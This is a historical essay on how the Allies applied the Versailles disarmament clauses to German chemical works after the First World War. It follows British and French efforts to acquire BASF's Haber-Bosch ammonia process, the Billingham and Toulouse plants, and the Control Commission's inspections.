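The treaty clearly covered shell-filling works, where workers loaded explosive into shells. Germany had to tell the Allies where each works was and get their approval, or close it within three months and surrender its special plant. The treaty allowed a few to stay open because the new army of 100,000 men needed ammunition. Burns and Urquidi list the army's permitted stocks, which included 204,000 rounds for its 7.7-centimetre guns and 67,200 for its 10.5-centimetre howitzers. The fate of the ordinary parts of a closed works, such as its boilers, sheds and railway sidings, remained open. A manufacturer could put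 these to peaceful use, and an army could later return them to military use.

The treaty was much harder to apply to a phosgene unit that supplied a dye works. Article 171 forbade Germany to make "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which included phosgene, and made no exception for industry. Read literally, it required Bayer to stop making phosgene for its dyes. It would also have stopped the manufacture of chlorine, which the army had used as a weapon too.

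The drafters are unlikely to have wanted to abolish chlorine. The article opens by giving the prohibition on using such gases as its reason, which supports a narrower reading under which Germany could make phosgene for dyes but not for war. Later treaties expressed this idea as the general purpose criterion, under which a chemical's intended use determines whether it is banned. According to The Trench, a website on the history of chemical weapons, negotiators first formulated the rule in full for the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, more than a decade after the Treaty of Versailles.

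On the narrower reading, Bayer could keep its phosgene unit but had to give up the chlorination and distillation equipment it had installed for diphosgene. Germany would still have had to disclose how it had made phosgene for the army. The treaty set no limit on how much phosgene a dye maker could produce or store, so BASF could have kept all its wartime capacity by claiming it expected more dye orders.

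For an ammonia oxidation unit, the permitted ammunition gives a sense of scale. Suppose that each of the 271,200 artillery rounds held 2 kilograms of explosive, a generous figure for guns of that size. The whole stock would need about 540 tons. If all of it were TNT, the nitric acid required would in theory be

540 × (3 × 63) / 227 ≈ 450 tons.

In 1918 BASF and Hoechst together made 515 tons of acid a day. Less than one day's output would have filled every shell the treaty let Germany stock for its guns and howitzers. Article 169 let Germany keep special plant necessary to equip its authorised army, but this exception could cover only a tiny part of the two firms' converters.

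The remaining question was whether the converters were special plant for making military material. There was a strong case against Hoechst, whose wartime acid plant was unprofitable in peacetime. The firm could answer that nitric acid was not a military product and that every dye maker used it. This was true, but it did not explain why a dye works should need 252 converters. The treaty did not specify how much acid capacity a civilian firm could reasonably claim, so the inspectors would have to choose a figure and defend it.

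An ammonia plant was further still from the wording. Ammonia is neither a weapon nor an explosive, and no article in Part V mentions it. The reparations chapter even assumed that Germany would go on producing it. Under Annex V, France could demand 30,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year for three years, which contains about as much ammonia as Oppau made in a month at its peak. (Coke ovens could have supplied that amount, so the demand does not show that the drafters wanted to protect Oppau.)

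The Allies could still have tried to rely on the word "intended". BASF had built Oppau in peacetime to make fertiliser, but Leuna in the middle of the war. If "intended" referred to a plant's purpose when it was built, the Allies could have challenged Leuna but not Oppau, although both used the same process. If it referred to present use, they could have challenged neither, because both were fertiliser works.

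Article 172 raised a different question about Oppau, which was whether Germany had to disclose the Haber-Bosch process. The article required the German government to disclose how it had made its explosives, including ammonium nitrate, which is made from ammonia. An Allied official could argue that the description had to cover how the ammonia itself was made from nitrogen and hydrogen. BASF had a strong reason to leave that step out, because it stood to lose its most valuable secret.

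## British attempts to learn the ammonia process at Oppau

Brunner, Mond, a British maker of soda and other heavy chemicals, wanted to learn the secret of the Oppau ammonia process. According to Travis, within twenty-four hours of the armistice the firm proposed to Lord Moulton that Britain send a commission to examine the works as soon as possible. A party of five reached Oppau at the end of April 1919, before Germany had signed the treaty and just after the rest of the British chemical trade had settled how many men it could send to the Rhineland.

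### What British chemists already knew

British chemists knew much of the science. Setsuro Tamaru, a Japanese chemist who had spent seven years with Haber's group, escaped to England when the war began. In November 1915 he gave a long lecture in Liverpool on his heat measurements for ammonia. Lieutenant Harold Greenwood, who led the government's wartime research on ammonia synthesis, had worked with Haber on a uranium catalyst. Anyone could read the British patents on the process and its modifications. In May 1918 an MP asked the Minister of Munitions whether there were about thirty of them (Hansard, 1918).

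The British lacked the engineering for the Haber-Bosch process. No British team had developed equipment that could withstand the working conditions, and by the armistice chemists at University College London had made only a small amount of ammonia in the laboratory. British chemists had done much better with ammonia oxidation. In 1918 the United Alkali Company was using the government's oxidation process at three works, and such plants ran on ammonia from coal. Britain could therefore already carry out the step closest to war use, and it wanted the Haber-Bosch process for a larger supply of ammonia.

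The government had committed itself to building a plant all the same. On 22 March 1918, according to Hansard (1925), the Minister of Munitions received permission for a factory at Billingham-on-Tees, in north-east England, that would eventually make 60,000 tons of ammonium nitrate a year. In theory that takes

60,000 × 34 / 80 = 25,500 tons of ammonia a year,

or about 70 tons a day. BASF had started Oppau with twenty, after four years of development. The British were planning to start from a laboratory bench.

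### Five men and a railway wagon

Herbert Humphrey, one of the five, had been assistant director of the Department of Explosives Supply. Greenwood had been to Germany in February with Hartley's mission. The others were Colonel George Pollitt, the chemist Frank Fox, and Captain A. H. Cowap, an engineer at Brunner, Mond. Unlike Hartley's party, which had promised to leave commercial secrets alone, these five came specifically to learn one.

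BASF had no legal duty to help the British, because Article 172, which required Germany to disclose how it had made its explosives, did not come into force until January 1920. The firm also had a strong commercial motive for silence. Travis (2021), in *First Steps*, describes how BASF declined to license the process after the war, preferring to use it as a bargaining tool in international deals and to control the world market in nitrogen fertiliser.

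The five stayed for about five weeks, until 5 June, whereas the Americans had covered both Oppau and Ludwigshafen in less than two days. They made notes and drawings, and learned that the Allies' wartime estimates of the process's running costs were far too high. They locked their papers in a railway wagon at Oppau for the journey home, but thieves sawed through its wooden floor and stole them.

Travis does not say who stole the papers. BASF had an obvious motive, but the works lay in the French zone, where the French had their own plans for the process, and there is no evidence beyond motive. The five men still remembered what they had seen, and the British firm also had some documents. Victor Parke, in his 1957 history of Billingham, described the party's report and plans as secret even from Moulton's colleagues. Either some papers had travelled separately or the visitors wrote and drew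 them again, though dimensions and pressures are hard to reconstruct from memory.

It is less certain how far BASF obstructed the visitors while they were there. Historians of BASF and of ICI (which absorbed Brunner, Mond in 1926), writing decades later, describe stopped machinery, refused answers and blocked access. Travis mentions none of this in his account of the mission. British ministers did not mention it in their answers to Parliament in 1925 either, although it would have supported their efforts to play down what the country had learned at Oppau.

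The evidence is better for the Oppau staff's general attitude than for particular tricks. They had tried to cut short Lieutenant McConnel's visit, and Travis found that other American officers who went there in 1919 were not always welcome. The staff are unlikely to have been more open with a competitor than with official visitors. The most reliable evidence of what BASF withheld, though, is what Brunner, Mond still had to find out after June 1919.

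### What looking could not teach

The catalyst was the easiest secret to steal because a sample fits in a pocket. In outline, BASF's chemists made it by melting iron oxide with small amounts of other oxides, then breaking up the solid when it cooled. Hydrogen in the converter then removed the oxygen and left porous iron. An analyst can find the elements in a sample and their proportions, but cannot learn from these alone how to treat the melt or how slowly to remove the oxygen. Mistakes in either step can produce a poor catalyst even when the ingredients and proportions are correct.

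At Brunner, Mond's laboratory in Northwich, H. E. Jones analysed catalysts that arrived from Germany between February and August 1919, and he was examining Oppau catalysts as late as May 1920. The first samples came in the month of Hartley's tour, well before the firm's own men set out. Whoever sent the samples interpreted the promise about commercial secrets narrowly.

The Americans also obtained samples of the catalyst, probably secretly, and passed them to the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory, a government laboratory in Washington. Alfred Larson developed a catalyst there similar to BASF's, and Travis has no doubt that he drew on the samples and on German patents. But having the catalyst was clearly not enough to reproduce the process. The laboratory needed just over five years to solve most of the problems of the synthesis, and ended with a unit that made three tons a day. Some of the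 delay may reflect a lack of urgency, since the United States had plenty of nitrogen from coke ovens, Chile and cyanamide.

The converter was harder to copy. From outside, a visitor saw a thick steel cylinder that hid Bosch's soft-iron lining. He could not tell by looking what the small holes in the shell were for, which steel BASF had used, or how the forge had treated it. In December 1919, six months after leaving Oppau, Humphrey reported for Brunner, Mond on tests of a chromium-vanadium steel at temperatures up to 1,200°F (about 650°C). Bosch (1932) chose the problem of apparatus as the subject of his Nobel lecture, from a field of work that he said had occupied hundreds of scientists.

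Visitors could see the gas purification equipment, but its operation was easy to misjudge. Carbon monoxide left over from making the hydrogen poisons the catalyst, so the works had to wash the gas before it reached the converter. A visitor could sketch the washing towers and ask what liquid was in them, but to copy the process he also needed to know how much impurity the catalyst could stand, how the staff tested for it, and what they did when a batch of gas failed. A mistake might show up only later, as a slow fall in output with several possible causes.

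Running the plant also had to be learned by practice, usually beside an experienced operator. The gas leaving the converter warms the gas coming in, so a change at one end soon affects the other, and operators must keep the converter from getting too cool or too hot. Stopping the machinery would therefore have made some sense, whether or not the stories about it are true. Five engineers could still have measured a stopped plant, but they could not have learned from it how to start the plant up or correct problems while it was running.

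Some of BASF's secrets, such as the composition of the catalyst and the design of the converter, could be written down and stolen by a thief or a bribed employee. The company also relied on tacit knowledge, which the people who have it may be unable to write down even if they want to. A rival can acquire this knowledge by hiring them or by repeating enough of their trials and failures. The BASF workman who balanced two gas flows for mustard gas by judgment was a small example. An ammonia works depended on many such men, and on engineers who knew which faults mattered.

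The president of a British nitrogen and carbide company thought the Haber-Bosch process could hardly spread far outside Germany, because running such costly and complicated plants required a high technical capacity. He had a commercial interest in this view, since his industry was committed to the rival cyanamide process. The need for expertise also made disarmament harder. The Allies could confiscate and copy drawings, but even if they had demolished Oppau, BASF's staff would still have known how to build and run an ammonia works, and Germany would have kept that part of its war potential.

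### Billingham and the two Alsatians

At the armistice, little stood on the Billingham site. The government had bought land, made roads, laid foundations and ordered some plant, committing about £1,000,000. It then considered finishing the factory as a peacetime project. In October 1919 the Cabinet received a recommendation to sell instead, on terms that would safeguard the state's interest in nitric acid for explosives. Britain wanted Billingham to be a fertiliser works that could also supply munitions, the same capability the Allies feared at Oppau.

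The government advertised the site widely and found no suitable applicant except Brunner, Mond. The purchase covered 266 acres. The minister who later explained the sale to Parliament dated the contract 22 April 1920, while Travis dates the purchase 24 April. One clause required the government to hand over all its information about processes once the sale was complete. The advertisement had not mentioned the Oppau information, though applicants could ask the Ministry of Munitions for more details.

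Brunner, Mond now had its own mission's findings, the government's papers, the catalyst analyses and research from an American associate, the Atmospheric Nitrogen Corporation. According to Travis, the American material was not enough for the firm to design a high-pressure converter. The firm's need for outside help with this implies that the five visitors had not brought the knowledge back from Oppau.

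In the autumn of 1920 two engineers from Alsace, August Koebele and René Adler, approached Brunner, Mond. They said they had worked with the high-pressure plant at Oppau and Leuna, and offered detailed drawings of Leuna along with suggestions for improving it. Brunner, Mond paid them on 20 December. The two engineers made a similar arrangement with the French chemical firm Kuhlmann. The deal with Brunner, Mond, which Travis calls industrial espionage, got the firm further than the official visit had, because the Alsatians had drawings of the right plant and could explain its shortcomings. Their help was nearer to tacit knowledge than anything the five official visitors had been able to sketch.

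Working from the drawings, the firm first set up an experimental plant at Runcorn in 1921. It began making ammonia at Billingham in 1923 with equipment closely modelled on Leuna's. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) described Britain as the only great power still without the means to make nitrogen compounds synthetically on its own territory. Hansard (1924) records that in March 1924 an MP asked whether the government would follow France, which had recently made an agreement with BASF for the process.

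Comparing Brunner, Mond's progress with BASF's at Leuna gives a rough measure of what the drawings left out. BASF made its first ammonia at Leuna a little over eleven months after building began. Brunner, Mond took at least two years from buying the Leuna drawings to making ammonia on a far smaller scale. Skill does not explain all of the difference, because BASF was building in wartime with state support and three years' experience at Oppau, while a British company in the slump of 1921 had less reason to hurry. But the experimental plant at Runcorn shows that Brunner, Mond thought it had something to learn that was not in the drawings.

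The size of the works points the same way. In March 1925, in an exchange printed in Hansard (1925), a minister put Billingham's output at around 120 tons a day. He did not specify the product, but went on to discuss the factory's ammonium sulphate. If he meant sulphate, the ammonia in it (34 parts in 132 by weight) came to

120 × 34 / 132 ≈ 31 tons a day.

Oppau reached thirty tons a day soon after it opened in 1913. Six years after five British experts spent five weeks at the plant, Britain appears to have still been more than a decade behind.

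By about 1920 the Italian chemist Luigi Casale had devised another ammonia process, which worked at some 800 atmospheres, four times the pressure BASF used. He built his first converter from the barrel of a naval gun. By the autumn of 1921, before Billingham had made any ammonia, a converter at Terni, in central Italy, was making two tons a day. Unlike BASF, Casale sold licences, and by the end of 1924 fifteen factories were using his process to make 80,000 tons of ammonia a year, almost as much as Oppau at its peak.

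Casale had studied gas reactions in Berlin before the war, and he knew that BASF had made the synthesis work, which was itself valuable information. Travis does not report that Casale used any secrets from Oppau. Casale's success is some evidence that others could develop ammonia synthesis without learning it from BASF, though they had to build converters, run them and fix what went wrong.

### The parliamentary dispute of 1925

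Five years after the sale, the MP John Beckett accused the government of giving the process away. In the Commons on 1 April 1925, he asked whether other bidders had known that the Haber process came with the factory "like a pound of tea" (Hansard, 1925). He had heard that members of the commission to Oppau had left government service on their return and taken paid posts with the buyer, and that no government department had received their report.

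Ministers gave Beckett little information. Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, the War Secretary, said that the papers were in a warehouse in Manchester (Hansard, 1925). Beckett asked him whether Colonel Pollitt had been on the commission and was now a director of Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates, the Brunner, Mond subsidiary at Billingham. Worthington-Evans replied that he had not the slightest idea. Walter Guinness, the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, refused to name the members, saying that they had gone as government representatives and deserved the same anonymity as civil servants (Hansard, 1925). Beckett pointed out that Pollitt had been writing to the Press Association about the matter.

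In his fullest reply, on 7 April, Guinness said that the Ministry of Munitions had sent the commission to Oppau and other chemical factories, and that its report had arrived in February 1919. He was almost certainly referring to the February tour, or to the British explosives specialists on it, because the Brunner, Mond visit did not begin until late April.

| | February party | Brunner, Mond party |
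|---|---|---|
| Time at Oppau | Mid-February 1919 | Late April to 5 June 1919 |
| Members | Included Greenwood | Humphrey, Greenwood, Pollitt, Cowap and Fox |
| Report | With the Ministry of Munitions in February 1919 | Secret even from Moulton's colleagues, according to Parke |

Beckett's information fits the second party. Pollitt belonged to it, and Humphrey was writing reports for Brunner, Mond by the end of 1919. If Parke was right about the secrecy, the rumour that no department had seen the report had some basis. Guinness was describing a different document, so he and Beckett could both have been telling the truth as they knew it. Greenwood went on both visits, which may have made the confusion harder to notice.

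Guinness also told the House he had evidence that the information from Oppau was "practically valueless" and that nobody in Britain was using it. His claim is believable for the February report. The visitors had little time at Oppau, and the ministry had their report within about two weeks of the visit. Such a report could describe an ammonia works but could hardly contain enough detail for an engineer to build one. By 1925 Brunner, Mond also had the Leuna drawings and two years of production experience, and no longer needed anything written in 1919.

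It is wrong as a verdict on everything Britain learned at Oppau. In the same reply, Guinness explained that information obtained since the armistice, particularly about chemical works in the occupied zone, had shown that the original Billingham scheme "would have to be much modified". The government had already committed £1,000,000 to the project, so information that made it rethink the scheme had some value. Guinness did not specify which visit had supplied the information, and by October 1919, when the Cabinet considered the sale, both parties had been home for months. Brunner, Mond learned from its visit that the Allies had greatly overestimated BASF's costs, which gave the British firm a reason to invest in a process that had looked too expensive.

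He also had a motive for playing down the information, because if it was worthless, the government had given away nothing of value. Yet he defended handing it over on the ground that Article 172 required Germany to disclose how it had made the chemicals in question. This defence was weak, because the ministry had the February report before the treaty existed, and the article required disclosure to governments and did not mention manufacturers.

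Travis rejects the charge that the government sold Brunner, Mond secret information about the process. He is right that the government had no working process to sell, since the firm was paying two Alsatians for drawings eight months later. But Beckett's complaint had some basis, because the contract promised the firm all the information the government had, including a confidential report. Rival bidders had to ask the ministry to find out what came with the land.

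The state kept supporting the venture. According to Hansard (1925), Beckett complained in May that the Treasury had guaranteed £2,000,000 of credit for Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates under a scheme meant for work that could not otherwise start at once. Guinness answered that the guarantee would speed up the work. Beckett then asked whether the government could at least get back the reports the company still had.

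## The French licence for the ammonia process and the seizure of 1923

French troops had held Ludwigshafen and Oppau since the end of 1918, so the French government could threaten BASF's plant, which no British firm could do. On 11 November 1919, BASF agreed to teach France the Haber-Bosch process. The French state's factory at Toulouse did not make ammonia until April 1927, and it used a different process.

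### What French officials asked for in 1919

The best evidence of French aims is the diary of Albin Haller, a chemist who advised the government on explosives. *Entre reconstruction et mutations* (Emptoz, Fauque and Breysse, 2018) includes several entries. On 3 January 1919 Haller noted that a colleague had returned from Oppau impressed by the ammonia plant. On 9 April Louis Lheure, who ran the state powder service, asked him to urge Louis Loucheur to make the Germans hand over the process. Haller did not think this would be hard to demand. In June a French military controller at Ludwigshafen told him what the catalysts for ammonia and nitric acid contained, and promised a report on how the works prepared its gases.

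These entries all concern acquiring the process, not demolishing the plant. Loucheur, whose committee had proposed controls on German arms factories in February, was now minister for industrial reconstruction. In May he launched a company to use the Haber-Bosch process, hoping to bring in France's large chemical firms. He therefore had a use for Oppau, at least until French engineers had learned to run such a plant.

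They learned little from visiting it. According to Gannon (2021), in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote*, BASF's staff met the French missions with passive resistance, and the missions failed to get the working secrets. Lheure wanted to keep other processes in play, could not persuade Loucheur, and resigned. On 23 July Georges Patart, a firm believer in the Haber-Bosch process, replaced him at the powder service. (Gannon is Patart's great-grandson and drew partly on family papers.)

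### Was there a plan to destroy the plants?

Later accounts describe a much harsher French policy. According to BASF's company biography, *Carl Bosch (1874–1940)*, the French delegation at Versailles threatened to close the ammonia plants by classing them as arms factories. Bosch was there as an expert for the German delegation and argued for keeping Oppau open. *Carl Bosch*, a biography from the German patent office (DPMA), credits him with helping to prevent the "imminent dismantling" of the nitrate and dye factories by warning of famine. *L'Actualité chimique* (2018), the magazine of the French chemical society, makes the strongest claim, that the Allies demanded the annihilation of the works that had made gas and explosives.

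None of these accounts cites an order, a draft or a minute to that effect, and two of them contain errors that make them less reliable. The patent office says that Haber's Nobel Prize supported Bosch's argument at Versailles, but the Swedish academy did not announce the prize until November 1919. It also says that BASF made more than 500,000 tons of ammonia a year for munitions, about twice the peak capacity of Oppau and Leuna. L'Actualité chimique dates the treaty to the end of 1919, but Germany signed it in June.

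The best-known story is that Bosch climbed out of the German delegation's guarded grounds one night to meet an adviser to the French armaments ministry. L'Actualité chimique tells it without giving a source. Gannon repeats it and names the adviser as Louis Frossard, a chemist who helped supervise the German factories, but his source for the escape is a web article by the L'Actualité chimique writer. The story therefore has at most one independent source, written a century later. BASF warns that anecdotes about Bosch have come to seem like established fact.

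L'Actualité chimique and Gannon also report that an inter-Allied commission rejected the French demand for the process on the grounds that it was commercial, not military. Gannon identifies this body as the Rhineland High Commission, which did not take up its powers until January 1920, after BASF had made its deal. If another Allied body made this ruling, it would have weakened any French attempt to class Oppau as an arms factory. The French may have threatened closure because they had lost the argument over disclosure, but this is a guess.

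A threat of closure is still believable. Article 168 let the Allies close arms factories within three months of the treaty coming into force, and Oppau had a large nitric acid plant. In the autumn of 1919 BASF could not know how the Allies would use that power. French troops could have stopped Oppau at any time, though closing Leuna, outside the occupied zone, would have needed the other Allies' agreement. But the evidence for a French plan to demolish the ammonia works is poor.

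The dates also make it unlikely that Bosch settled the matter at Versailles. Frossard introduced him to Patart, who signed the agreement for France as head of the powder service. Patart took up that post almost a month after Germany signed the treaty. Bosch may well have made his offer in June, but he did not have an agreement until November.

### The terms

Bosch offered to explain the process and to send German chemists and engineers to help build works in France. The French state was to pay five million francs in two instalments. BASF had asked for fifty million, according to Emptoz and colleagues. The 90 per cent reduction suggests that BASF was under pressure to sell, although its first asking price is weak evidence of what it expected to get.

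There was also a royalty on each kilogram of nitrogen, which France would owe once its first factory reached 30 tonnes of nitrogen a day. In ammonia that is

30 × 17 / 14 ≈ 36 tonnes a day,

slightly less than the 40 tons a day that Oppau was making a year after it opened, according to the German patent office. BASF would therefore earn no royalties until France had a works of useful size, which gave it some reason to help.

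The sources disagree about how long the contract ran. Emptoz and colleagues give five years, and Gannon gives fifteen from the day production reached the threshold. Both can be right if France had five years to take up the licence and would then pay royalties for fifteen. This would explain why the French parliament had to ratify the agreement before November 1924.

The terms Gannon sets out do not restrict what France could make from the ammonia. France would owe BASF the same royalty whether it used the ammonia for shells or fertiliser.

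What France promised about the German plants is less clear. Gannon writes that the agreement safeguarded all the German factories and their secrets, and BASF writes that it allowed Oppau and Leuna to keep making ammonia. But in the passage Gannon quotes, Patart told the French Senate on 4 March 1924 that the state had bought the necessary know-how for a group of industrialists who wanted to use the process. He did not mention sparing any factories. Each side had a motive for its version, since BASF's presents Bosch as a rescuer, and Patart would have had trouble explaining why France had bargained away part of German disarmament. In any case, France could promise only its own restraint, because the Control Commission belonged to all the Allies.

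### Article 297 and the *tour de main*

*Ruhr Occupation* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1923), a newspaper report from Paris that May, traced France's right to use the process to an agreement "arising from article 297 of the Treaty." Article 297 let the Allied governments keep or sell German property on their own territory, including BASF's French patents. The article could not have been the direct basis of the November 1919 licence, because the treaty was not yet in force. The French decree that opened German patents to French manufacturers dates from 15 January 1920.

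The article was useful in bargaining. Both sides knew by November that France would soon control the patents, so BASF could not charge much for permission to use them. Patart told the Senate that the state already had the patents and had bought the *tour de main* (the knack) of making them work. This knack is close to tacit knowledge, which no article of the treaty could transfer. Article 172, the disclosure clause, could at most have produced a description of the process.

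The five million francs paid for access to the people who ran Oppau. France already had plenty of descriptions of the process. In April 1922 Patart gave French engineers a full lecture on it using only published documents, chiefly the reports of official missions that the American government had printed. He added that BASF's basic patents would expire in 1923 and 1924 anyway.

### What each side kept

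France gained access to the process, and BASF kept its plants, its staff and its customers. Patart estimated in 1922 that Oppau and Leuna would soon make 800 tonnes of fixed nitrogen a day, or 300,000 a year, more than four times what France had used before the war. According to BASF, fertiliser made up 45 per cent of its sales in 1925.

The German firms made other deals in the same period. Gannon reports that the French national dye company agreed to pay them about six million Swiss francs, and half its net profits for 25 years, for help with dyes. The Reparation Commission settled for about 7 per cent of the German firms' output between 1920 and 1925, although the treaty allowed it a quarter. Technical supervision inside the factories lapsed, and the remaining controls dealt mainly with prices. If Gannon is right about the supervision, the Allies lost a way to watch Germany's war potential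 while they were buying knowledge from its chemical firms.

The French might have gained little by demolishing Oppau. On 21 September 1921 an explosion in a fertiliser silo there killed more than 500 people and, according to the patent office, destroyed almost the whole nitrogen plant. Bosch began rebuilding within days. BASF still had its engineers and its plant at Leuna. However, nobody was forbidding BASF to rebuild, so a demolition order backed by an army would have delayed it longer than the accident did.

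The bargain made sense for French security only if France built its own plant and could run it. Otherwise, France would have paid for a licence it did not use while Germany kept its capacity.

### Four years without a factory

Loucheur's company began to break up before the licence existed. Two days before Germany signed the treaty, the glass and chemicals firm Saint-Gobain joined Air Liquide to form Grande Paroisse, which would exploit a French ammonia process invented by Georges Claude. Claude's process ran at about 900 atmospheres, compared with 200 for BASF's, and passed the gas through several converters in a row instead of recirculating it. Lheure, who in April had wanted to make the Germans surrender their process, became managing director of Grande Paroisse.

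He and Patart each defended the process that his own organisation had adopted when they argued in front of the French civil engineers in May 1922. Patart calculated that Claude's arrangement raised costs by at least 25 per cent. Lheure used Patart's own method and calculated that Claude's ammonia was more than 18 per cent cheaper than BASF's.

A second group of firms, led by Kuhlmann, still favoured the German process. The state wanted the works as far as possible from the German frontier, and in 1920 the war minister chose Toulouse, nearly 800 kilometres away. The site was better suited to an explosives reserve than to private investors. The Belgian firm Solvay withdrew in March 1920, and the Lens coal mines hesitated before dropping out later. In April 1921 the finance minister, Paul Doumer, objected to the state using the Haber-Bosch process to compete with Claude's.

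Parliament finally created a state nitrogen office, the Office National Industriel de l'Azote (ONIA), on 11 April 1924, seven months before the agreement with BASF would have run out. It voted 200 million francs for the Toulouse works, forty times the lump sum for the licence.

### The seizure of May 1923

While the licence lay unused, France took over the plant it had been trying to copy. French and Belgian troops had marched into the Ruhr in January 1923, after Germany declared that it could not keep up its reparations. Ludwigshafen is well south of the Ruhr, in territory the French already occupied. The Paris report of 17 May announced the seizure of BASF's works there. A second report, the Evening Post's *French Seize Goods* (1923), dated 23 May, said the French had occupied the works at Oppau and Dorsten. These may have been two steps or one event reported twice.

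The second report valued the goods seized at Dorsten at billions of marks, which meant little while the mark was collapsing, and gave no figure for Oppau. Holding the works gave France control of any stocks there and a way to press Germany over reparations.

There is no sign that the seizure of 1923 gave France the working knowledge it lacked. By then, French officers had been inside the works for more than four years, and BASF had been under contract to explain the process for three and a half. If the occupation had taught French engineers to run a high-pressure plant, ONIA would probably not have needed Germans to install one five years later. The seizure may even have done harm, because the engineers whose help France had bought worked for the company it was seizing. After the Ruhr conflict, Kuhlmann, which had taken over the French dye company, refused to honour the dye agreement, but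 the ammonia agreement survived.

The *Chronicle* also reported that the powder factory at Toulouse was being converted to make nitrates from air on a large scale. The report was premature, since parliament did not approve the money until eleven months later.

### The works at Toulouse

In 1924 the commission planning the factory compared the costs of the three available processes, in millions of francs, using assumptions that favoured the German process.

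| Process | Installation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Casale | 11.4 | 6.1 |

The ammonia process France had paid to learn was the most expensive option. Talks with Grande Paroisse over Claude's process failed over price, and the commission chose Casale's process for the synthesis. Emptoz and colleagues use the minutes of ONIA's board to trace what happened next.

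BASF wanted royalties even if France did not install its process, refused liability for accidents, and would not pass on improvements it had made. The French conceded the first two points in October 1924, but relations broke down again in February 1925. In November 1925 ONIA ordered equipment for separating nitrogen and purifying hydrogen from a company that Patart had founded to exploit his own patents. Nobody had built such equipment before, and the company could not guarantee its output. Patart resigned as ONIA's director-general twelve days later. By January 1926 two board members were openly regretting that the works had no BASF unit.

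The Toulouse plant started up on 10 April 1927. Between 10 March and 10 April 1928, it made 637 tonnes of ammonia, or about 20.5 a day, roughly what Oppau had made when it opened in 1913. The tower for washing out carbon monoxide was too small and absorbed only about a quarter of what the designers had expected. That spring a converter tube burst, and inspectors found four cracks, each about ten centimetres long, inside another. The French steelmaker had great difficulty making tubes to the required standard. Gas purification and converter steel were also what visitors to Oppau had found hardest to learn about by observation.

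In September 1928 the board decided to add a unit using the German process, and German engineers came to install it. In the month to mid-June 1931 the works ran two of its six Haber converters and made 42 tonnes. This must be a daily figure, since it would be very little for a whole month.

The works was running steadily at last. A table in Roux and Douffiagues (1935), in *La politique de l'azote*, credits Toulouse with about 80,000 tonnes of ammonium sulphate in 1931–32, out of 359,000 made in France. The ammonia in it comes to

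80,000 × 34 / 132 ≈ 20,600 tonnes a year,

or 56 a day, less than a quarter of Oppau's output in 1918.

In 1930 France had still hardly begun on ammonia oxidation, the step closest to military use. Roux and Douffiagues, two former or serving French officials, found that French works turned less than a tenth of the nitrogen they produced that year into nitric acid. From May 1931 the government restricted fertiliser imports, partly to encourage firms to build nitric acid plants.

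In Britain, Brunner, Mond was making ammonia at Billingham in 1923, four years before Toulouse. Much of the French delay was political, and Toulouse produced its first ammonia three years after the vote of 1924, not much longer than Brunner, Mond took after buying its drawings of Leuna. The costs are harder to compare because the price paid to the two Alsatians is unknown and both countries spent far more on building than on information. France had paid for BASF's help but tried to manage without it during the first years at Toulouse.

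## The Control Commission in the chemical factories, 1920 to 1927

The Control Commission began work in January 1920, two months after BASF agreed to teach France the Haber-Bosch process. Its officers had to decide which chemical plant counted as war material, a term the treaty did not define.

### Staff, powers and cost

General Charles Nollet of France ran the Commission from Berlin. Its three branches covered troop numbers, fortifications and armaments. The British general Bingham headed the armaments branch, which dealt with weapons, munitions and the factories that made them, so his officers were responsible for chemical works. According to Burns and Urquidi, Nollet had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks for all three branches. A separate naval commission still had 236 officers in August 1921 to supervise a navy of 15,000 men.

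General Morgan, a British member of the troops branch, thought the commissions far too small, and Burns and Urquidi agree. Even so, if a third of Nollet's officers had inspected factories in pairs, the 56 pairs could have made more than 5,000 visits in a hundred working days, at one works a day. But a day was not long enough to inspect a large chemical works, as the American chemists had found at Hoechst in 1919, and the Commission had too few people to leave chemists inside the plants.

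The Control Commission could not punish anyone. Burns and Urquidi point out that its powers were closer to the French *contrôle*, meaning inspection and audit, than to the English "control". If a firm refused to cooperate, for example by turning an officer away from an acid plant, the Commission had to appeal to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied ambassadors in Paris. A military committee under Marshal Foch advised the ambassadors, and the heads of government made the largest decisions themselves.

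Germany paid for the inspections. The US State Department puts the cost at about 21.8 million gold marks for the military commission, 3.8 million for the naval one and 3.1 million for the bodies that supervised aviation. The military commission's seven years of work cost less than four times the subsidy that had started BASF's acid production in 1915.

The Commission also started late. Almost seven months passed between the signing of the treaty and the day it took effect, and in that time the Allies had no inspectors in most of Germany. Nobody could check the Germans' claim that they had destroyed a lot of war material in those months.

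### From declaration to ruling

Inspection began with a list of arms works, which the treaty required the German government to supply. German officials were therefore the first to decide whether an acid plant belonged on it. The Commission could visit a works they had left off, but only if it had some reason to look there.

The treaty did not require the inspectors to give notice of a visit, but in practice they worked through liaison officers from German bodies called Peace Commissions, who were supposed to get them into barracks and factories. A liaison officer had to know where he was going, so surprise was difficult. If he failed to turn up, the man in charge of the site had an excuse to keep the inspectors out.

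Once inside, the inspectors had to decide what was war material. The Conference of Ambassadors left the interpretation to them, and Morgan complained that the task was nearly impossible. He asked whether a field kitchen was war material, and how anyone was to tell war explosives from commercial ones. Burns and Urquidi think factories posed a worse problem than finished goods. Their example is nitrogen compounds, which could be used to make either fertiliser or gunpowder.

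Bingham described a ruling in which his branch distinguished military from sporting rifles, though he admitted that "the machinery for manufacturing the two is practically the same." A gunmaker could therefore keep his machines by switching to sporting rifles. If the inspectors treated nitric acid in the same way, a chemical firm could keep its converters by selling fertiliser.

After the ruling, the Germans had to surrender the equipment, destroy it, or convert it to peacetime use, unless the inspectors had released it.

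### Hydrogen, gas masks and a testing office

Hydrogen plants, which supplied gas for airships, were an easy case because the treaty listed them among the aviation equipment that Germany had to give up. Burns and Urquidi report that the demolition of hydrogen factories was going normally by the end of 1920 but was not finished.

BASF made far more hydrogen than any airship base needed. The 250 tons of ammonia that Oppau made in a day at its peak contained

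250 × 3 / 17 ≈ 44 tons of hydrogen,

or about 490,000 cubic metres at ordinary pressure. That would have filled seven of the largest wartime airships. The Allies demolished the plants that served airships and left BASF's alone, so they were going by the customer and not by the chemistry.

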